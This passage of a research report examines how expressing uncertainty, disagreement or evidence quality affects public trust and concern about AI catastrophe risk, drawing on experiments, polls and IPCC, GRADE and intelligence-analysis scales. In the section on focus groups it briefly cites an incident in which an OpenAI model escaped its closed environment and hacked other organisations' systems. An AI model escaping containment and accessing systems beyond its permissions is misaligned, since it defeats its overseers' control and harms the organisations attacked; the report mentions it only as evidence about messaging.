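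Gustafson and Rice counted several different things as negative effects, so the pattern is weaker evidence that experts lose trust by disagreeing than it looks. In ten of the 17 publications, the negative effects included people thinking that scientists were less certain, which is what a report of disagreement ought to convey. Only four of the 17 recorded lower credibility for the message or its source. Their table also lists an experiment on electromagnetic fields in which disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge, a possible exception to the rule that disagreement never helps.

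More recent reviews suggest that the average effects are small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined the results of 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. Admitting limits to knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement had an effect of −0.12. An effect of 0.09 means that if you picked one person who had read the admission and one who had not, the first would rate the message as more credible about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the admission had no effect.

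Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies showed no significant effect. Some kinds of uncertainty may still raise trust slightly while others lower it, because small gains and losses can cancel out when studies are combined.

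An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, started from the idea that admitting uncertainty lowers people's trust in a message when the evidence supports what they already believe. If so, a researcher who presents evidence of danger from AI but calls it inconclusive might disappoint a worried listener and seem more honest to a sceptic.

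### Ranges and vague hedges

How speakers express uncertainty seems to matter more than whether they express it. Gustafson and Rice's review includes five experiments by van der Bles and colleagues (2020) with 5,633 participants. In these experiments, saying in words that a figure was uncertain slightly reduced trust in its source, but giving a numerical range did not.

A team including van der Bles and Schneider later tested this with COVID-19 statistics and more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the statistic but did not affect trust in its source. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, saying only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

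Ranges can sometimes reduce trust, however. In a Norwegian trial described in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, a message about glasses as protection against COVID-19 seemed less trustworthy when it gave a margin of error along with a plain-language description of the uncertainty. In an American version, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. Describing the quality of evidence as "uncertain" or "low" can also reduce trust, and the two labels have similar effects.

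*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which people received advice about an uncertain event. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. An adviser can therefore confidently give a 60% chance without claiming to know what will happen.

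This helps a weather forecaster more than an AI researcher, who may have no range to be confident about. A climate experiment by Howe and colleagues (2019), which Gustafson and Rice also include, is closer to the AI researcher's situation. In it, 1,174 Americans read predictions about rising sea levels. Giving a best and a worst case as well as the most likely outcome increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of their message. The increase disappeared when participants also read that nobody could predict the full effects because of storm surges. However, the experiment does not show that people would trust scientists less for admitting this than for hiding the uncertainty altogether.

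People may therefore trust a speaker who puts the risk from AI "between 1% and 20%" more than one who says "we don't know", provided the speaker can defend the range. Explaining a forecast's limitations may also increase trust. In an experiment by Nakayachi and colleagues (2018) on earthquakes, which scientists cannot predict precisely, people trusted scientists more when a risk estimate came with an explanation of its limitations.

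### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

Most of these experiments measured trust immediately after people read the message, but a speaker who sounds certain also risks being proved wrong later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people read a government representative's statement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Admitting uncertainty did not necessarily reduce trust at first. When people then learned that the vaccines worked less well than the representative had said, trust generally fell, but less among those who had read the uncertain version.

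Dries, McDowell and colleagues studied a similar reversal in *When evidence changes*. Their 800 participants read an invented statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. The claim later proved wrong. The researchers concluded that communicating uncertainty protects against a loss of trust.

The lesson applies to anyone who says that an AI system is safe. If the system later causes serious harm, a company that had described what its tests could not detect would probably lose less trust than one that had promised there was no danger. The lesson also applies to people who give confident dates for a catastrophe that doesn't happen. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 has a harder problem. If extinction doesn't happen by then, the forecast would still be reasonable, but many people may remember only that the forecaster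 predicted disaster. Those who rule out extinction wouldn't lose trust if it happened, because nobody would be left.

### Trust, belief and concern

A message can change trust in the speaker, belief in the claim and concern about the risk in different directions. In three experiments by Johnson and Slovic (1995) on chemical hazards, giving a range made people trust the source more but think it less expert, and made the risk seem greater. Gustafson and Rice therefore overlook a loss in the speaker's apparent competence when they state that numerical uncertainty had no negative effects. In an experiment by Han and colleagues (2011), giving a range for the risk of cancer made people worry more without making them think the risk was higher.

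Admitting gaps in knowledge can also make people find a message less credible, feel less inclined to agree with it and think the risk is lower. Han and colleagues (2018) found this in a representative sample of 2,701 people, using vaccine messages that said knowledge was incomplete and might change. This is the clearest warning in the review against expecting "nobody knows" to make people take AI risk seriously.

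Gaining trust doesn't necessarily increase concern either. Frewer and colleagues (1998) gave people information about genetically modified organisms, and those who initially opposed the technology were more accepting of it if the information mentioned scientists' uncertainty. If people react to AI in the same way, a company that admits what it doesn't know could reduce opposition to its products without making them safer.

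Few experiments directly compare admitting gaps in knowledge with expert disagreement. In one by Markon and Lemyre (2013), 434 people read about a risk from tap water. Disagreement between experts lowered trust in the source, while admitted gaps made people more willing to take the action the message recommended. This case is easier than AI because people can usually do something about their own drinking water.

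Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, compared all four kinds of uncertainty from their later review. Expert disagreement had some negative effects when the topic was climate change, but not when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. The other three kinds had no significant effects. Climate change is a partisan issue for many Americans, which could explain the difference. If AI risk becomes as partisan, reports of expert disagreement might become more damaging.

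### When both statements are true of AI

There are things no AI expert knows, and AI experts also disagree with each other, so a journalist could accurately report either that nobody knows or that experts are divided. Readers would probably draw different conclusions from the two reports.

When experts say "we do not know", people will mostly conclude that the question is hard and won't blame the experts, if they react as the insurers did to a shared range. The experts will probably lose little trust, and perhaps none if they can explain why they can't know the answer. But people may also become less concerned, as Han's participants did, or assume that every expert is neutral, when some researchers think a catastrophe quite likely.

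Readers told that "experts are divided" may conclude that some of the experts are incompetent or biased, and that they should work out which ones to believe. Those who already have an opinion can choose the experts who share it, and those who don't may favour whoever sounds most certain. However, they also learn that informed researchers take the danger seriously, which they may not learn from "nobody knows".

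A speaker can admit both ignorance and disagreement and explain how they are connected: "Researchers have no test that could show whether people would keep control of a system far more capable than today's, so they rely on judgement, and their estimates range from below 1% to above 25%." This gives people a reason for the disagreement other than incompetence. The insurers' tolerance of conflicting hurricane forecasts suggests this explanation could help, but none of these experiments tested it.

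The explanation also has to be accurate. Field's survey suggests that many AI experts disagree because they have different beliefs about how future systems will behave, and some are confident in those beliefs. A speaker who says that all the experts admit they don't know would be inventing a consensus, and anyone who had heard a confident expert on either side would have good reason to distrust the speaker.

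## How do people react to uncertainty about AI catastrophe in particular?

Far fewer experiments have tested uncertain messages about AI than about health or climate change. No published experiment appears to have told some people that the chance of an AI catastrophe is unknown and told others that it is a certain number, falls within a range or is disputed. Researchers have surveyed one audience before and after a talk, tested warnings that differ in content but not in certainty, and run many polls.

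### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

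Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and separately rated their confidence in that answer from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (a firm, unchangeable view).

About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. Of these, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, and the median jumps 20 points when enough people move up one range.

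Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed most. Nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and their confidence rose by 0.80 on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. But people can feel surer without having better evidence. The audience heard arguments for an hour but did not learn a tested way to estimate the probability. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no such method exists, newcomers who left more confident in a figure had a less accurate idea than before of how much anyone knows.

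The audience was also unusual. People chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 57% of those matched put the risk at 40% or more before it began. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Someone who thinks the idea is absurd might have become more dismissive after the same talk.

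The study also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions an hour apart without hearing the talk. Some of the audience may have raised their estimates to please the speaker or because the people around them seemed worried. Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of changes was 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upward than if upward and downward moves were equally likely. That makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that the arguments caused the change. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who were least impressed left early, the matched answers exaggerate the effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, but Soares was both the speaker and a co-author.

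Everyone at the event heard the same speaker make the same case, so even a control group could not have shown whether he would have been more or less persuasive if he had said that nobody knows.

### Arguments, counterarguments and headlines

The closest thing to a test of a disputed warning is a set of informal polls by the research group AI Impacts. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read an argument and then estimated it again.

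In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one poll in 80. The researchers then removed the counterarguments, and in the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

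This suggests that adding a rebuttal can turn a slightly alarming message into a reassuring one. However, the comparison is between polls, so the people who saw counterarguments may have differed in other ways from those who did not. A counterargument also gives people a reason to think the danger is smaller, whereas hearing that experts disagree or that nobody knows does not.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. How convincing people rate a message is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

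The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. One reader of the results pointed out that many participants' own estimates were higher, with a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who starts at 11% and learns that experts say 5% has a reason to worry less. Similarly, telling people that nobody knows the risk might preserve a high estimate that an expert's number would lower, but AI Impacts did not test that.

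Larger and more careful experiments exist, but they test the effect of a warning's topic. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

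The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and job losses, which people thought more likely than catastrophe throughout. Warnings about extinction can therefore modestly change what people think AI could do, but Hoes and Gilardi did not compare confident headlines with doubtful ones.

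Other experiments with AI messages also leave out certainty, including Field's, which gave AI experts passages to read. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes surveys that asked people about losing control to AI after they read texts, but the surveys were designed to study language that makes AI sound human.

### Do extinction messages fail to mobilise people?

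Some campaigners think talking about extinction is a mistake, whether or not the speaker sounds certain. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. It also points out that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement, and that few people search online for "AI extinction".

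In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, they saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and worst or second-worst among most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 10%. The extinction message would rank lower but still be worth using. It could rank the same if it persuaded nobody. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to include a group that saw no message and count how many people in each group signed. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct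 experimental evidence that the psychological effects they describe apply to AI.

A poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 gives some support to the idea that belief in extinction does not lead to action. The poll, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), found that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who said extinction was likely did not name AI in their top two. But a poll cannot show how a message would have affected these voters, and they may not have meant "likely" very seriously.

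People may also take extinction warnings more seriously after hearing of a real incident. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups to test a script about AI risk on conservatives and liberals. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and it convinced liberals more than conservatives. The second version replaced these warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment and hacked other organisations' systems. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), future catastrophe then stopped seeming like implausible fearmongering.

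The incident is only one possible reason for the change, because there was no control group and the firm also changed other parts of the script, including an open admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. It is a plausible reason, though, since people who cannot judge a probability can still judge whether something similar has happened.

The evidence shows that Americans find extinction less compelling than jobs or children when they have to choose between them. Researchers don't yet know whether extinction messages fail to mobilise people, or whether they would work better or worse if the speaker admitted that nobody can give the odds.

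### Does expert discord produce a conflicted public?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that disagreement among AI experts contributes to a conflicted public response to the technology. He cites surveys about jobs, trust and governance, which show that opinion is mixed but cannot show why.

People could have mixed feelings about AI without having heard any experts. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 58% expected a negative effect on jobs. Someone who holds both opinions has good reason to be conflicted. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes that a substantial share of people choose "equally excited and concerned" when a poll offers that option.

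"Conflicted" can also mean that members of the public disagree with each other, even if each of them is sure. Disagreement among experts could cause this if people choose the experts who share their views. The reverse is also possible, because journalists may look for experts on both sides when their readers are divided. To test Jedlička's claim, researchers would have to show some people experts who disagree and others experts who agree, then measure both how torn each person is and how much people's opinions differ.

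### What polls do with "don't know"

Pollsters rarely ask whether people think the risk of AI catastrophe is unknowable. Polls that offer "not sure" or "don't know" combine people who may never have thought about the question with people who think nobody can know the answer.

The share of people who say they are unsure depends heavily on the question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, 8% were not sure about AI's overall effect on the United States, 30% were not sure about its effect on competition with China, and 1% were not sure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate it. People who had not used AI in the past month were three times as likely as heavy users to be unsure about its overall effect (15% compared with 5%). None of the questions was about catastrophe. In Britain, King's College London (2026) found that between a quarter and a third of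 2,000 people chose "don't know" for general statements about AI.

Polls also differ in how they count uncertain people. When Pew Research Center (2026) offers "not sure" as an answer, it reports that answer separately. When it doesn't, it counts telephone respondents who say they don't know under "no answer", together with people who skipped the question online. A small "no answer" figure therefore does not mean that few people were unsure.

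Fewer people may now be undecided about AI. In polls by Research!America (2026), the share unsure whether AI's promise or its risks mattered more fell from about 15–17% in 2020 to around 9% in 2026, while the share who chose the risks rose from about 33% to 49%.

Answers about extinction itself depend on the wording of the question. Android Central reports an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults in which most said AI might one day destroy humanity, a much weaker claim than the one 27% of voters called likely. In earlier research by Rethink Priorities, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. In 2023 YouGov let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race, so that the poll would not force them to accept that it could. Adding an answer such as "nobody can know" would likewise avoid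 forcing people to accept that the chance can be estimated.

### An experiment that would test it

A study could test the effect of saying "nobody knows" by randomly assigning people to read one of four messages. Each message would begin with the same short account of how people might lose control of AI, attributed to the same researcher, and only the last lines would differ. The wording below is invented.

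| Message | What participants would read |
|---|---|
| Confident | "The chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%." |
| Hedged | "The chance is probably around 10%, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 19%." |
| Disputed | "Some experts put the chance at 1%. Others put it at 19%." |
| Unknown | "Nobody knows how likely this is, and there is no reliable way to work it out." |

A fifth group would read about AI without any mention of catastrophe, to show whether the warnings have any effect. The first three messages all centre on 10%, so differences in how people respond to them should come from how the researcher expresses uncertainty. The fourth gives no number, and its readers might worry less only because they imagine one below 10%. Asking everyone for their own estimate would help detect this. Participants should type their estimates in a text box, because AI Impacts found that people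 gave much lower figures when they chose from buttons. "I don't know" and "nobody can know" should be separate options.

Researchers should ask separate questions about concern, trust and support for policies. For trust, they could adapt the five ratings in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which cover credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. The policy questions should name specific measures, such as a duty to report dangerous incidents. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people supported such measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so telling people that nobody knows the risk might lower their concern without changing their support for regulation. Researchers should also ask participants for their views on AI risk about a week before they read any study materials,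 to check whether worried and sceptical people react in opposite ways.

The groups would have to be large, because in other fields uncertainty has changed trust by only about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two groups, each needs about 1,600 people, so five groups need 8,000. If a fifth of them dropped out, the researchers would have to start with 10,000, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments. With 1,600 people in each group, a measured difference of zero would make a real difference of more than about 0.07 standard deviations unlikely.

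The same people would answer the same questions again about four weeks later. Researchers would have to wait until then to explain that they had written the messages themselves, since explaining earlier could change the answers. The follow-up should also ask participants what the researcher had told them, because some of those who read "nobody knows" may by then remember being told that there was no danger.

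## How can the quality of evidence be stated separately from likelihood?

A person who hears "nobody knows how likely this is" and later remembers "there is no danger" has confused the quality of the evidence with the likelihood of the outcome. Climate scientists, medical researchers and American intelligence analysts have systems for reporting the two separately. The systems differ on whether experts should give a likelihood when the evidence is poor, which matters a great deal for AI catastrophe.

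### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team writing a chapter should rate a finding. The team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good research give the same answer. The team also rates the degree of agreement as low, medium or high.

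These two ratings guide the team's choice of a confidence level, which can be very low, low, medium, high or very high. No formula converts the ratings into a level, so two careful teams could give the same finding different levels. Confidence is separate from likelihood, so a team can have high confidence that something is unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own assessments before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it.

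Likelihood has a separate scale of seven terms, each standing for a range of probabilities. For example, "likely" means 66–100% and "very unlikely" means 0–10%. The team can base a likelihood on statistics, models or a survey of experts, but whether it should give one depends on how much it knows.

| What the authors know about a quantity or event | What they should report |
|---|---|
| Too little to measure it or understand what drives it | Ratings of evidence and agreement only |
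| Whether it will rise or fall, but not by how much | Confidence if possible, otherwise ratings of evidence and agreement |
| Its size to within about a factor of ten | Confidence if possible, otherwise ratings of evidence and agreement |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| A probability | A likelihood, which should have high or very high confidence |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, which should have high or very high confidence |

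Authors should not use "about as likely as not" (33–66%) when they don't know the likelihood. That would repeat the mistake of treating a 50% forecast for an untested bent coin as a measurement.

IPCC authors who give a probability need not state their confidence if it is high or very high, so "very likely" with no confidence level beside it is supposed to mean that the evidence is good. Practice is a little looser. Kopp and colleagues show that, for sea level, the latest IPCC assessment called some medium-confidence ranges "likely" but gave no likelihood to low-confidence ones.

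If a panel applied these rules to AI catastrophe, it would probably stop at the first row of the table and report "limited evidence, low agreement". The panel could get a number from a survey of AI researchers, but it would need high confidence in that number before reporting it as a probability.

### GRADE in medicine

Medical reviewers commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the quality of all the evidence on how a treatment affects one outcome, such as stroke, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, normally starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without deciding who gets the treatment, normally starts at low.

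Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies had serious flaws, contradicted each other, were too small to give a precise answer, or tested different people or treatments from the ones in question. They also do so if they suspect that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

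A rating of evidence quality can be given next to an estimate without changing it. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes an infographic that *The Lancet* produced in June 2020. The infographic gave a 16% chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission without eye protection and a 5.5% chance with it, and rated the certainty of this evidence as low. In GRADE, a low rating means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, not that eye protection works less well than estimated.

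Nobody can run a randomised trial of an AI catastrophe, but GRADE's rule on indirectness, which covers studies of different people or treatments from those in question, has a clear equivalent for AI. An experiment on today's chatbots is only indirect evidence about a system far more capable than people.

### Confidence in American intelligence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets rules for analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of seven terms or its listed synonym, such as "remote" for "almost no chance". The table lists these terms beside the IPCC's.

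| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

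The IPCC calls a 15% chance "unlikely", while an American intelligence analyst would call it "very unlikely". Neither set of terms suits estimates of AI catastrophe. The IPCC's "unlikely" covers the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction, the AI experts' 3% and an estimate of 25%, although the largest is more than 60 times the smallest. An American analyst would have to call a 3% chance of extinction "almost no chance" and would have no term for 0.38%.

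Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, which can depend on the judgement's logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic. The directive does not define confidence levels, but most agencies use the National Intelligence Council's levels of high, moderate and low. The council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, generally uses high confidence for judgements based on good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence. Low confidence means it is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or from questionable sources.

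US intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A National Intelligence University research paper (2024, written in 2019) describes the confusion that led to this rule. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability that a judgement was valid and letters for confidence in the sources, but dropped the experiment. The agencies' flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes included confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then required the agencies to express uncertainty properly, but senior officials still complained that they could not understand the confidence statements.

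Even with the rule about separate sentences, agencies continued to disagree about what should count towards confidence, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

Under the directive, analysts should also give every judgement that would be useful to their readers, even when it is difficult and they might be wrong. An analyst asked about AI catastrophe would therefore be expected to give a likelihood and say that confidence in it was low, whereas an IPCC team would probably give no likelihood. Defenders of subjective probability would side with the analyst, and Narayanan and Kapoor with the IPCC. Each rule suits its audience, since an official who must decide tomorrow may want the best available guess, however weak, while members of the public may assume that a number from an official panel came from a reliable method.

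### How separate are the two ratings?

Some combinations of likelihood and evidence quality make no sense, because someone with poor information cannot be almost sure of a forecast. In an invented example from the National Intelligence University, analysts judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow. The university calls it nonsensical to change the forecast to "almost certainly" with low confidence.

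Poor evidence usually doesn't justify near-certainty that something won't happen, either. The exceptions are cases where general knowledge is good evidence. For example, you can be nearly certain that a stranger was not born on 29 February, because few people are. An expert who says that the evidence on AI is poor but that catastrophe is virtually impossible should be able to name the general knowledge that justifies this confidence.

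The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed a precise link between the IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales. They start with a set of probability distributions for an unknown quantity and sort them by plausibility. In their example, the quantity is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The two most plausible distributions put the chance of more than 6°C at almost zero and at just under 10%. Bradley and his colleagues would then report a chance of 0–10%, or "very unlikely", with medium confidence. Adding less plausible distributions may widen the range but could let them report it with high confidence.

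The principle is easy to see at the extreme, since everyone can be completely confident that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0 and 100%. But *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical critique, gives good reasons to doubt that IPCC authors could follow the procedure. For most climate variables, nobody has produced probability distributions that each combine all the evidence, or has a principled way to rank them by plausibility. The distributions would also all draw on the same evidence, so a confidence level that depends on how many are included cannot measure how much evidence there is. AI researchers would face the same problems with less evidence to work from.

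Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) instead divide an analyst's confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information would change the estimate. For AI catastrophe, the evidence is weak and opinions vary widely, but it is less clear how much new information would change anyone's estimate, since few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds.

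In one of their experiments, each part separately affected how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In another, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the parts apart when making political forecasts.

### Do readers understand the terms?

Neither scale works if readers misunderstand its terms. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities terms such as "very likely" meant in them. Answers varied widely and often differed from the IPCC's definitions, even among participants who could consult a table of those definitions. Participants who read sentences with the numbers printed beside the words gave answers closer to the definitions.

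Another remedy is to choose probability terms based on the meanings people already give them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such a vocabulary for climate science, with four terms that cover the whole scale from 0 to 100% without overlapping. People understood it better than the IPCC's vocabulary, and a similar one for intelligence analysts improved on the analysts' official guidelines.

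Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how 1,202 people interpreted probabilities given in words, numbers or both. When participants saw numbers, with or without words, their interpretations were closer to the intended values and they distinguished better between low and high probabilities.

People still confuse likelihood with evidence quality when likelihood is given as a number. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Both the analysts and the other participants consistently confused probability with confidence.

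Suppose, for example, that an analyst puts the chance of an event at 60%. A reader might take that to mean 55–65% if the analyst has high confidence, and 30–90% if the analyst has low confidence. Lower confidence should widen the range but leave its midpoint roughly the same. Irwin and Mandel found that confidence terms moved the midpoint of people's ranges more than they changed the width. A reader making this mistake might take "60%, low confidence" to mean, for example, 35–45%, and so think the event less likely than not. Likelihood terms also caused confusion. When other tasks asked about "likely" and "unlikely" separately, about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants gave inconsistent numbers.

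The word "confidence" probably contributes to the mistake. In ordinary speech, "I have low confidence that the train will arrive on time" means I expect it to be late. "Low confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe" therefore sounds like a prediction of safety, even if the speaker means only that the evidence is thin. Friedman and Zeckhauser's results suggest that people may do better with a description of what is lacking than with the word "low", but their second experiment tested whether people could separate the parts of confidence from each other, not whether they could separate confidence from likelihood.

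### What a quality label does

Schneider and colleagues tested labels for evidence quality on the eye-protection infographic. In the first of two trials, 949 American adults saw the 16% and 5.5% figures with the quality of the evidence labelled high or low. Participants rated the information and the protection on seven-point scales.

People who saw the "low" label rated the information as less trustworthy than those who saw "high" (an average of 4.11 against 4.74, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations). They also thought eye protection was less effective (by 0.27 standard deviations) and were less inclined to wear it (by 0.18). Half the labels said "quality" and half said "certainty". The choice of word made no reliable difference to these ratings, although people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

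The second trial, with 1,191 people, added a version with no label.

| Label on the evidence | Trustworthiness of the information | Effectiveness of eye protection | Intention to wear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

The "low" label reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations and perceived effectiveness by 0.19 compared with no label. The gap between "high" and no label was not statistically significant, nor were the differences in intention. Ratings without a label were about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high", and a trial of this size could miss a small difference, so Schneider and colleagues' conclusion that people treat unlabelled evidence as high quality is slightly too strong. But people clearly do not assume that unlabelled evidence is weak.

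A probability given without a confidence level is more likely to mislead people about AI than about the climate. IPCC authors are supposed to leave out the confidence level only when they have strong evidence, so readers who assume the evidence is strong are usually right. No such rule applies to someone who says on television that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, but viewers may still assume the evidence is strong.

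All the participants saw the same two percentages, so those who read "low quality" and rated eye protection as less effective may have made the same mistake as Irwin and Mandel's readers. Or they may have reasoned well, since someone who already doubted that goggles do much should change their mind less for weak evidence than for strong evidence. Similarly, someone who thinks AI catastrophe almost impossible should stay closer to that view if a 10% estimate comes with a warning about its evidence. Someone who starts at 50% should stay closer to 50%, so the danger will seem greater to them than if they had seen the estimate without the warning.

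Sometimes the quality of the evidence is itself unknown. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three further experiments, with 6,489 people in Britain, that used an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. The 1,942 participants in the first experiment read that 8 in 100 would. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because data were lacking.

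Both warnings lowered trust and made people less willing to use the figure in decisions, and the reason given for the warning made no reliable difference. The effects were small. The version people read accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in trust and 0.8% of the variation in willingness to use the figure. Across the three experiments, a "high" label had much the same effect as no label, and an "uncertain" label had much the same effect as a "low" one. People who hear that nobody can judge the evidence on AI risk may therefore treat it as poor evidence.

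Public health officials may be tempted not to label evidence as low quality, so that people follow their advice. Schneider and colleagues think this could be unethical, because people react to unlabelled information as if good evidence supported it. In the argument about AI, campaigners have a similar incentive to leave the label off frightening estimates, as do companies to leave it off claims that their products are safe.

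### One claim written three ways

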